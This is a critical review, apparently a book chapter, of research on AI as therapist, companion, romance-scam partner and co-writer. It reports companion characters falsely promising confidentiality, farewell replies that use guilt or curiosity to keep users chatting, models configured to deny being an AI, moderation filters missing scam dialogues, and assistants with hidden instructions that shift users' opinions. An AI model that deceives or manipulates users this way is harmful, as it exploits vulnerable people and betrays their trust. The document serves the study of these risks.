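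A transcript can prove what a chatbot wrote to someone in a crisis, but it can't easily prove that the person would otherwise have lived, because people often turn to a chatbot when they are already very unwell. The estimate that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking or another emergency every week also calls for caution, because among 800 million people, many would be in that state whatever the chatbot did. The estimate is better evidence of how important ChatGPT's replies are than of how much damage they do.

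### The record of what a client has said

Therapy clients disclose what frightens them, whom they cannot refuse and what they do when they are lonely, because treatment works poorly if they hide it. This openness gives anyone who wants to manipulate them an unusually good opportunity. After a few months, the record of a client's conversations shows her weak points and when she feels each one most. A human therapist's notes can contain the same information, but the law restricts what the therapist may do with them. A chatbot's operator holds this information on whatever terms the user accepted when she signed up.

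In the consumer groups' test, the researcher asked each of the five characters whether it would share what the user was saying. All five replied that the conversation was confidential, and one added, "That's a promise." But the company's terms gave it the right to distribute and commercialise whatever users typed. The same terms governed every chat on the site, but users who think of a character as a therapist have more reason to believe such a promise.

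The promise became a legal problem when Character Technologies went bankrupt and put its business up for sale, including users' conversations. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that the company had collected private conversations about users' mental health through characters posing as psychologists, therapists and doctors. A coalition of states quoted the promise from the consumer groups' test in its own filing, as Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office quoted another of the five replies, according to Smalley (2026) in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*.

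The company's written policy was not much clearer. It allowed the company to disclose information in a sale of its assets, while a separate notice stated that the company did not sell personal information for money, according to Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The judge ordered the appointment of an ombudsman to advise on users' privacy. By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) states that the sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

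The company then announced a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which would keep the site running. Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* reports that the company insists it is not selling to a data buyer. The company says adults' data would move with the platform so that they could keep their accounts, and no data from under-18s' accounts would move. *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026) reports that the deal still needed court approval in early December, when the states and the ombudsman asked for a week's delay. Even if the buyer handles the data responsibly, an adult who told a "therapist" about her marriage after being promised confidentiality would have her account transferred to a company she has never heard of.

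The false promises are well documented, and court records show the proposed transfer. Since December 2025, Meta has also used people's conversations with its chatbots to choose which advertisements they see, although this is not evidence that it singles out people in distress. A more sinister possibility is that an operator, or someone who buys or steals the record, uses a client's confessions to influence her. The experimental evidence that this would work is thin, since the user profiles in Shen and colleagues' experiment made no significant difference.

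Blackmail requires no such skill, and it has already happened to patients of human therapists. In 2020 a blackmailer who had obtained records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, demanded money from thousands of its patients and threatened to publish what they had told their therapists.

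## AI as companion

Vastaamo's patients confided in a professional because they wanted treatment. People may tell an AI companion the same things simply because they enjoy its company, but no licensing board oversees the companion and no professional duty binds it. Most companion apps, which offer an AI character for friendship, romance or emotional support, tell users that the character is an AI. Users of these apps therefore face more risk from forgetting this, or from the character's hidden purposes, than from not being told. Other AI companions are passed off as people, most obviously for fraud.

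### What people get from a companion app

A lot of AI companionship happens in products that aren't marketed as companions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults before an experiment. About a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT (68%) were far more common for this than AI designed for companionship (5%). Teenagers seem to use companions more. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, cite a national survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had tried one and more than half used one at least a few times a month.

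Many users are grateful for their AI companions. The young adults interviewed in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) had romantic relationships with AI characters and felt that these partners understood, validated and supported them. One woman felt "much more emotionally stable" and found it easier to keep taking her medication. Another participant preferred such relationships to human ones because "artificial intelligence is always positive". A third could not tell whether the AI had given the right answer or just the one they wanted to hear, but thought it had helped either way.

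One man's companion suggested ways of coping with stress, such as physical activity, and he then stopped his medication and his therapy. He considered this a success, and it may have been. But the "therapist" characters that Hengesbach and Winters tested led their user towards a similar decision by agreeing with her, and a companion that is always positive is poorly suited to challenging such a decision. Interviews like these record how people feel about a relationship, which matters, but they can't show how the same people would have fared without it.

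### Loneliness and dependence

*Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) cites experiments and reviews that found short-term improvements in mood and loneliness, as well as reports of addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms and self-harm. To study effects over several weeks, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 participants to different versions of Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta. Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, some about personal matters and others about British politics.

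The versions differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. To control this, the researchers trained a *steering vector*, a list of numbers, v, that shifts the model's replies towards warmth and intimacy. While the model was computing a reply, they added a multiple of v to its internal state, h:

h′ = h + λv

The researchers set λ to five values from −1 to +1. At zero, the model behaved as usual. Positive values made it joke, profess feelings, claim experiences and show interest in the user, while negative values made it cold and formal.

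In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Attachment did not fade in the same way, as people with warmer versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended over the month, and this sadness grew from week to week. They also scored about 6 points higher on wanting AI companions in future. The effects were strongest at a moderate dose, λ = 0.5. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3 without any steering.

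This attachment brought no measurable benefit. Emotional and social health were practically the same with warm and cold versions of the AI, and the confidence intervals exclude average differences of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation. People who discussed personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, too small for anyone to notice in themselves. Every participant used an AI, so the randomised comparison cannot show how a month with an AI differs from a month without one. Kirk and colleagues also compared participants with a group who had talked to the AI only once, and found no difference for those who discussed personal matters, but they had not assigned people to these two groups at random. A general sample also includes few desperately lonely people, so the findings may not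 apply to them.

They also looked for signs of dependence by checking whether each participant's liking for the AI, and sadness at leaving it, rose or fell over the month. In 23% of participants, liking fell while sadness rose. This figure means little by itself, because people's ratings fluctuate, and random changes would put roughly a quarter of participants in each of the four possible combinations of rises and falls. The difference between versions of the AI is better evidence. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. For people who also discussed personal matters, as most users of companions do, it was one more in every 11.

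A trial of Replika, one of the best-known companion apps, is evidence against the simple claim that such apps are addictive. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming, according to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). However, the 183 participants were not seeking a companion, and people who are may be the ones at risk. The review also covers an experiment in which chatting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than chatting with a supportive chatbot. A fair test would compare a companion app with what the user would otherwise have, which for some users is no company at all.

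Longer studies have to follow people who chose a companion for themselves. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them about a year later. Those who had used the characters most intensively at the start tended to confide in them more and use them more for companionship a year on. At the follow-up, heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The connection is weak. One standard deviation more intensive use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and one standard deviation less time with people went with about 0.14 standard deviations lower well-being. Multiplying the two links one standard deviation more intensive use to about 0.02 standard deviations lower well-being.

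The researchers call this displacement, but they measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside chatbot use and well-being. The cause may run the other way, as when a woman chats more because her friends have moved away. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) similarly describes loneliness as both a cause and an effect of problematic internet use. Zhang and colleagues also lost 63% of their participants, and the heaviest users were among the least likely to return. They adjusted for this, but adjustment cannot show what the users who left would have reported.

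Other surveys have found links in the opposite direction. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou, China, who used AI for company were less lonely, especially if they had few human ties. But users who were more dependent on the AI were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most clearly among lonely people. These studies cannot separate cause from effect either. Companions probably have a small average effect on well-being, but they may help some people a good deal and harm others.

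### How a labelled companion can mislead

A user who knows that her companion is an AI can still be wrong about whether it is attached to her. Some claims of attachment are false whether or not AIs can have feelings. A language model computes only while it is processing text, so a companion that writes "I was thinking about you all day" is describing something that did not happen, unless the operator runs it between conversations. Such claims can affect how users behave. People who become dependent on Replika often see it as having needs and emotions that they must look after, according to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. A user who sees her companion this way might cancel dinner with a friend to comfort it.

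The claims may also change what people believe about AI in general. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants who spent a month with a relationship-seeking AI scored about 5 points higher, on a 100-point scale, on belief that AI really is conscious. Most still did not believe it, and a single conversation had no such effect.

Users can also be wrong about what an AI remembers. Kirk and colleagues gave some versions of their AI, but not others, access to the participant's earlier chats. Participants rated the AI's memory of them at 84 out of 100 with access and 33 without. Yet even when the AI had no access, participants rated the warmer versions 13 points more personalised than the colder ones. A user may therefore feel known by a system that has retrieved nothing about her. She may also forget that the operator has a full record of what she wrote. Across all versions, participants rated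 their comfort with sharing personal information at an average of 68 out of 100.

The character's purpose is the hardest thing for a user to check. Companion apps make money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, all of which benefit from longer use. The user probably knows that the company wants her money, but not whether this affects what her companion writes when she mentions going to bed. Some companion laws now require a reminder that the character is an AI, but the reminder doesn't help her find out.

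Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of single conversations, the setting in which Kirk and colleagues found that warmth appealed to people most. This training could produce a clingy companion even if nobody at the company intended it.

The company that operates a companion can also change it. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users reacted with something like grief (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, 2025). *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) argues that such changes deserve study in their own right because the relationships affect users' well-being.

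### What happens when users say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues looked for signs of a hidden purpose when users try to leave. People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the window. In three collections of real conversations, 11% to 23% contained a farewell, as did more than half of the longest ones. The app can therefore detect that a user is about to leave while there is still time to reply.

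The researchers tested six widely used companion apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye such as "It's time for me to head out". Two of the researchers classified the app's reply. On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies were emotionally manipulative by their criteria. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none in 200 conversations.

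De Freitas and colleagues then measured the effect of five of the six tactics. In an online experiment, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. When they said goodbye, Jessie replied either neutrally or with one of the five tactics, and they could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table gives each tactic's share of the 374 manipulative replies in the apps and its average effect in the experiment.

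| Reply to the goodbye | Share in the apps | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Claims that leaving will hurt the companion | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Describes holding the user back | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
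| Carries on as if there had been no goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined two tactics. Every tactic in the experiment kept people chatting longer than the neutral farewell did. The paper's best-known claim is that manipulative farewells increase messages "by up to 14×", and the averages in the table give nearly 16×. These multiples are large because the neutral farewell drew only about one further message for every four people. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic gained a little over three messages and 82 seconds.

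That tactic was the line "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Most people would ask what the thing was, whoever wrote it. In the neutral reply, the companion wished the user a calm and peaceful day and closed the conversation. The experiment did not test an ordinary friendly question for comparison, such as what the user was doing that evening, so part of the effect may come from leaving a conversation open rather than from manipulation. This objection is weaker for the reply in which the companion grabbed the user by the arm, which also kept people in the conversation about four times as long as the neutral reply.

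Curiosity explained why people stayed after a promise of one more thing, and anger helped to explain the extra messages, as when people told Jessie off. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. When Jessie forbade one participant to go, the participant suggested talking again after eight that evening. People who respond this politely seem to have forgotten that they are talking to a program, though they may also be polite out of habit or because they find it funny.

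In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked equally well whether people had talked to the companion for five minutes or fifteen. The tactic apparently does not need a trusting relationship, so its success is weak evidence about what the role of companion adds. Fifteen minutes is also very little time to form a relationship. Guilt had no effect on people who had just met Jessie, but it might work on someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year.

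In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The possessive replies averaged 74 out of 100 for holding the user back and 70 for claiming to be hurt, compared with 46 for a neutral reply. The promise of one more thing, the tactic that kept people longest, averaged 43, no higher than the neutral reply, so a company that relied on complaints to find manipulation would miss it.

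De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the apps' makers intended the replies to work this way. The replies could have come from instructions, training or the characters themselves. On three of the apps, the researchers chose popular characters shown on the screen, and some may be possessive because users like them that way. Without such intent, Susser and colleagues would not count the replies as manipulation. Tarsney still might, since most of the people whose conversations De Freitas and colleagues read had already repeated that they wanted to leave.

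### The case for companion apps

Character.AI told Pennsylvania that its characters are fictional and meant for entertainment. That answer is more convincing for companions than for characters presented as doctors. A user who picks a jealous vampire as her boyfriend wants him to object when she leaves, and adults spend hours on novels and video games that hold their attention by similar means. Maurich Novelli and colleagues, who are critical of companions, quote a user who found a more restricted mental health app scripted, impersonal and "frustratingly dumb". Safety rules that make a companion colder can also hurt people who come to it in distress.

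About a quarter of the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues reached after a year (108 of 439) had stopped using it, and De Freitas and colleagues say the companion app industry loses many of its customers in the long run. These apps therefore probably don't trap most of the people who try them, though they may trap some, since the most intensive users were the least likely to have stopped.

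The satisfied users have a stronger argument than the companies. They know the companion is an AI, they feel better for using it, and many have no human alternative. If a lonely widower talks to a character for an hour each evening and has told his daughter about it, it is hard to say who has been wronged. But this argument depends on him knowing what he agreed to, including how the app makes money and what it does with the things he tells it in confidence. It also does not justify the app using curiosity or guilt to keep him from leaving when he says goodbye.

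### Romance-baiting scams

In a romance-baiting scam, someone builds a friendship or romance by text over weeks or months and then steers the victim into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* divides the scam into three stages. In the *hook*, workers send out masses of messages, often pretending to have the wrong number, and drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious. In the *line*, they become part of the victim's daily life through affectionate messages and an invented life story. In the *sinker*, senior staff take over, show the victim false profits, and press for larger sums until the money is gone. The paper cites estimates that accounts linked to such scams have laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency over four years.

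The researchers interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025 to learn how the business works. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors whom criminal syndicates had forced to work in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also spoke to five victims. They found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and for safety they took notes instead of recording.

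In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87%, or about 260 people, worked on the hook and the line, typing messages. The paper's summary applies this percentage to scam labour in general, but the researchers calculated it for only this division. The split between typists and senior staff seems common, since 127 of the 145 insiders described a systematic handover. The typists' work is scripted and text-based, so a language model could in principle do most of it.

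From late 2024 the interviews also covered AI, and all 34 insiders interviewed in this period said ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Workers used it to polish their tone, translate, and draft replies based on the conversation so far. Brief face-swapped video calls were also routine. Some operations were trying out AI-written opening messages or letting one worker chat with several victims at once. No insider reported a scam, or even a full stage of one, that ran without people. They said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying to use a model.

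Most of this is hidden AI assistance, because a person is still typing to the victim. Full automation would turn it into concealed AI. The paper presents that change as inevitable as models become cheaper and police raid more compounds. It may be right about the incentives, but interviews with 34 people cannot establish when the change will happen, and people who have escaped from a compound may not know what its managers have done since. People will probably keep handling the sinker the longest, because one mistake at that stage can waste weeks of work.

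### Seven days on WhatsApp

The syndicates would have little reason to automate if victims trusted an AI less than a person. The researchers tested whether people do, using volunteers who believed they were joining a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer messaged two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI posing as one. Both followed a plan based on scammers' manuals but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform.

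Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew, leaving 22 in the analysis. They trusted the AI more than the person on a score that combined several questionnaires (p = 0.007, meaning that chance would produce a difference this large in fewer than one in a hundred such studies). The gap was clearest for emotional trust and the feeling of connection. The gaps on two narrower measures, reliability and trust online, could have been due to chance. The volunteers also sent at least twice as many messages to the AI as to the person, and one called the AI's company "almost addictive".

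Some volunteers had doubts. One asked the partner whether he was using AI to write his replies, accepted the explanation that he was typing between work projects, and afterwards said, "can't believe my new friend wasn't real". When the AI forgot a name or introduced itself twice, volunteers accepted its apology for being forgetful. Once the researchers revealed that one of the partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers picked the right one. The researchers attributed this to hindsight. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the volunteers had evidently noticed differences during the week but had not concluded that their friend was a machine.

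The most quoted result is that 46% did what the AI asked and only 18% did what the person asked. Among 22 people, that is about ten and four.

| Partner | Installed the app | Reported share | Rough 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | About 10 of 22 | 46% | 27% to 65% |
| Person | 4 of 22 | 18% | 7% to 39% |

The paper's summary gives the p-value of 0.007 in the same sentence as these percentages, but that value belongs to the trust scores. The researchers describe the difference in compliance as significant without reporting a test for it. Because every volunteer had both partners, the right test (McNemar's) ignores people who treated the two requests alike. It counts those who installed only the AI's app, b, and those who installed only the person's, c. Here b − c = 10 − 4 = 6, but the result depends on an overlap that the paper does not give:

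1. If all four who obliged the person also obliged the AI, then b = 6 and c = 0. The chance of six out of six falling on the same side is 2 × (½)⁶, or about 0.03, which would count as significant by the usual standard of 0.05.
2. If only three of the four also obliged the AI, then b = 7 and c = 1, and the probability rises to 0.07.
3. With less overlap it rises further, to 0.18 if nobody obliged both.

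So the difference in compliance is suggestive at best, and one person's choice could decide whether it is significant.

The two requests also differed. The person recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity app, each with its own pretext. Two days earlier, the AI's character had mentioned helping a friend improve the app. More people may want a productivity app than a puzzle game, or want to do a favour for someone who has worked on the app. The researchers could have ruled this out by swapping the apps for half the volunteers.

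The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and did this as part of their regular work. A scammer with months of practice who faces punishment for failing might well do better, as the researchers acknowledge. Because there were so few human partners, the comparison depends heavily on how charming each one was. The AI also had the advantage of being available whenever a volunteer wrote, except when it pretended to be asleep at night.

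Nearly a third of those who enrolled dropped out, for lack of time or interest according to the researchers. If the bored volunteers left, the 22 who remained were the ones who liked their chats most. They came mostly from a university community, and the researchers suggest that less digitally skilled people would be easier to deceive. But the volunteers had a reason to trust that real victims lack, because both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team. Installing an app for a university study is also much less risky than sending savings to a stranger, so the 46% is a poor guide to how many people would lose money.

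The experiment also does not show how much the concealment mattered, because no volunteer had a partner who was openly an AI. The extra trust may have come from the AI's attentive replies alone, though Kleinert and colleagues' finding that a human label increases closeness suggests that the concealment played some part. The best-supported result is that an AI could pass as human for a week with people who had no reason to suspect one, and that they liked it at least as much as they liked a real person.

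### Why safety filters missed the scam

Model providers could in principle stop this use. But the researchers found that they could set models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to deny being an AI, and the models kept up the denial every time they were asked. The researchers reported this to the companies in August 2025.

The researchers also tested three filters that developers use to screen conversations for harmful content: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation tool and Google's Perspective. They used a model to write 250 week-long dialogues covering the hook and line stages, and experts on these scams checked a sample for realism. The filters flagged 2%, 19% and 2% of the dialogues respectively, but the researchers counted none of these as detecting a scam, because every flag was for something innocent, such as a teasing compliment that OpenAI's tool labelled as harassment.

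Llama Guard did catch 98% of a set of tax scams, in which the messages contain threats and demands. The romance dialogues contained neither, because until the sinker the scammer writes like a kind and attentive friend. The other two filters are built mainly to detect abuse, so it is not surprising that they missed every kind of scam. Still, OpenAI's tool flagged 47 of the 250 romance dialogues and only one of 250 ordinary chats. Even a flag raised for the wrong reason could bring a scam to a reviewer's attention, but the test included no honest courtships, and a filter that reacts to flirting would flag those too.

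The researchers recommend judging whole conversations, for example by looking for rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. This may not help a model's provider if people continue to run the scam's final stage themselves, because the talk of money will come after the AI has left the conversation.

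## AI as artistic partner

An AI can mislead an artist, who trusts whoever helps with the work, or a listener, who trusts the artist. A listener who enjoys a song by an invented band may never find out that the band isn't real, and it is harder to say what she has lost than it is for the victim of a romance-baiting scam, who eventually finds out because the money is gone.

AI sometimes secretly creates work that is released under a human name or credited to an invented band. The audience doesn't know that the artist is an AI, or that a real musician is passing off an AI's work as her own. Other artists knowingly use AI as a co-writer, as when a novelist plans her chapters with ChatGPT.

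An artist could also collaborate with an AI while believing it is a person. In a hypothetical case, a singer meets "Dan", a language model she takes for a person, in an online forum for songwriters. They swap verses for months, and Dan tells her that her chorus is dishonest and that she should write about her divorce. She shows Dan unfinished songs and trusts his taste, partly because he has described a divorce of his own. None of this is technically difficult, since volunteers in the WhatsApp experiment took an AI for a new friend for a week, and it would not be surprising if it had already happened.

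### An invented band

In June 2025, a new band called The Velvet Sundown released two albums fifteen days apart and gained a million monthly listeners on Spotify. Its Spotify profile named the members, including a singer called Gabe Farrow, according to The Fader's *The Velvet Sundown's AI saga is 2025's weirdest music story* (2025). GBH's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025) recounts that many people came across the songs in Discover Weekly, Spotify's personalized playlist of recommendations, or in playlists with hundreds of thousands of followers. Someone who claimed to belong to the band gave interviews about its use of AI, then admitted that he had made it all up to fool journalists. After days of speculation, the Spotify profile changed to describe the group as an "ongoing artistic provocation", and The Star's *'We're AI,' popular indie rock band Velvet Sundown admits* (2025)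 reported that its music came from AI.

The million monthly listeners were not necessarily all deceived. Many probably heard one song in the middle of a playlist and never wondered who had made it, and others may have come out of curiosity once the rumours started. The people most clearly deceived were those who read the profile and believed Gabe Farrow was a real person.

Real musicians may hide AI assistance too. The Decoder's *The flood of AI music is reshaping how streaming platforms handle new uploads* cites a Rolling Stone investigation which found that leading producers and songwriters were using AI generators and keeping silent about it for fear of a backlash. The head of Suno, which turns written instructions into songs, compared this to the weight-loss drug Ozempic, which he said everyone uses and nobody talks about. He has an obvious interest in people believing that, but a singer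 who works with such a producer could be getting AI-generated melodies without knowing it.

### How much AI music people hear

The best figures on AI-generated music come from Deezer, a streaming service that uses its own software to look for fully AI-generated tracks. In April 2026 it was receiving nearly 75,000 of them a day, or 44% of all uploads, up from about 10,000 a day just over a year earlier. By July the share was about half, according to Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*.

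People listen to very little AI-generated music. The Decoder reports that AI tracks account for 1% to 3% of Deezer's streams, and that 85% of those streams are fraudulent, mostly bots playing tracks to collect royalties. The remaining 15% amounts to between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams on Deezer. A man in North Carolina pleaded guilty to collecting more than $8 million by using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI songs. Deezer removes AI tracks from its recommendations, so people may hear more of them on services that don't.

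In November, Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reported that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who had joined Deezer from other services in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. This is compatible with a tiny share of listening. If a fraction q of all tracks are AI-generated and a library contains n tracks chosen at random, then

P(at least one AI track) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

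For a library of 500 tracks, this comes to 57% when q is about 0.17%, or one track in 600. A detector that wrongly flagged one human track in 600 would produce the same 57% even if the libraries contained no AI music.

In the accompanying survey, which the polling company Ipsos carried out in eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists were free of fully AI-generated music. If these users resembled the new subscribers, only 43% had playlists free of it, so at least 31% (74 minus 43) were mistaken. But the two groups may well differ, since people who move their playlists to another service probably have larger collections. Deezer also licenses its detector to other companies, so it benefits from concern about hidden AI music.

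### Whether listeners and readers can tell

In a survey by Deezer and Ipsos, 97% of people could not tell AI music from human music in a blind test. This is the share of people who failed the test, not the share of answers that were wrong. If a test asked people to classify five songs and counted a single mistake as failure, about 97% of those who guessed at random would fail.

In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played people pairs of songs, one that a Suno user had shared on Reddit and one from a collection made in 2019, before Suno existed. They analysed the answers of 308 listeners who had passed an attention check and knew none of the songs. When listeners picked one song as the AI's, they were right 66% of the time if the two songs sounded alike, but 53% of the time, no better than chance, if the researchers had paired them at random. Similar songs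 may be easier because the listener can compare the voices and the production directly. In 43% of answers, listeners instead said that both songs were AI-generated, that neither was, or that they couldn't decide. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did people who knew AI music services. On a streaming service, though, listeners would not hear each AI song paired with a human one.

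In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry...*, Porter and Machery (2024) showed 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a famous poet such as Emily Dickinson and five that ChatGPT had written in that poet's style. Readers correctly judged whether a poem was by a human or an AI 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and took the AI's poems for human more often than the poets' own. In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems for qualities such as beauty and rhythm. People who were told that an AI had written the poems rated them lower, whether or not one had, but those who were told nothing about the author preferred the AI's poems, according to Nature Asia. Porter and Machery think that non-experts find the AI's simpler poems easier to follow and mistake the complexity of human poems for an AI's incoherence. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent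 and Banal*, takes a much lower view of the AI's poems than these readers did.

Some literary education doesn't seem to help readers much in telling AI poems from human ones. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates judged six poems each and were right 51% of the time. In *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), four readers with more than ten years of schooling in classical Chinese poetry also did badly with poems in that tradition. None of these readers was a professional poet or critic.

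People are especially likely to think that a human made the works they love. In a 2024 survey on the blog Astral Codex Ten, readers judged which of 50 pictures were human-made. AI had generated 26, and the typical reader got 60% right. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of the 11,123 participants. They judged their own favourite picture human-made 76.6% of the time, while other participants judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The difference was similar for AI-made and human-made favourites. Even among participants with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and many of them believed that a person had made it.

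People may enjoy a picture more because they believe a human made it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a human made it. Chen and colleagues found the same link between enjoyment and belief in a human author in Porter and Machery's data, where readers had rated each poem before guessing its author. This order fits the idea that enjoyment comes first, but readers can easily start guessing about the author while they read. Either way, people are least likely to suspect that an AI made the work they value most.

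### Influence while the work takes shape

A co-writer can influence a work from the first sentence, proposing themes, words and judgements while the artist is still working out what she thinks. She may not yet have a firm view that would make her resist a suggestion, and once she has built a verse or chapter on that suggestion, it can be hard to say whose idea it was.

In *You, Your Therapist, and ChatGPT*, the therapist Piatakhina Giré describes two clients who knew they were working with an AI. One, a musician, had started composing again after years of creative paralysis. She called writing lyrics "more transcription than writing". The other, Lucy, was so ashamed of her writing that she could hardly show it to anyone. She outlined a novel with ChatGPT, joined a writing group, found the shame unbearable and went back to ChatGPT to finish the book. When she reread it, it felt both hers and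 not hers, and she showed it to nobody. Both women did things they had been unable to do alone. But people rely on an artistic partner for candour as well as encouragement, and Piatakhina Giré thinks the chatbot would probably have praised Lucy whatever she had told it. These two cases were chosen by a therapist who believes in human presence, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

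### A writing assistant with an opinion

Experiments on this kind of influence have used short opinion pieces instead of art. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which worked like the autocomplete in an email program:

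1. When the writer paused for three-quarters of a second, the program sent her text to the model.
2. The program added a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good for society or, for the other half of these participants, why it is bad. It repeated the instruction just before her latest sentence, because the model otherwise tended to follow her own argument.
3. The suggestion appeared in grey, letter by letter, and she could accept it word by word or keep typing.

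Participants whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that it is good, and the assistant biased against it had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Each assistant moved opinions by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The presence of an assistant can't by itself explain these shifts, because the two versions moved opinions in opposite directions.

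Laziness does not fully explain the change in what people wrote either. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the effect persisted among those who spent four to six minutes on the post. Few participants noticed the bias. Only 10% of those who agreed with the model's slant said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. However, Jakesch and colleagues asked about people's earlier opinions only at the end, so they could not reliably track how each person's opinion had changed.

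*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up study by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues. In its first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Those whose AI assistant suggested text in favour of the tests ended nearly half a point closer to that position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. About 30% accepted none of the suggestions, but their views also shifted towards the AI's position. People who chose to reject every suggestion were probably less sympathetic to that position to begin with, so this self-selection is more likely to hide an effect than to create one. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their views shifted less, which suggests that writing with the AI influences people beyond the effect of its arguments.

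The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Only participants with a biased assistant moved from their earlier positions towards the AI's. The researchers warned some of them about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Roughly three-quarters of those with the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

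People may rely less on AI in writing tasks when it is framed as having values, as *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found. This may not protect their opinions, though, because people who accepted no suggestions in Williams-Ceci's experiment also shifted their views.

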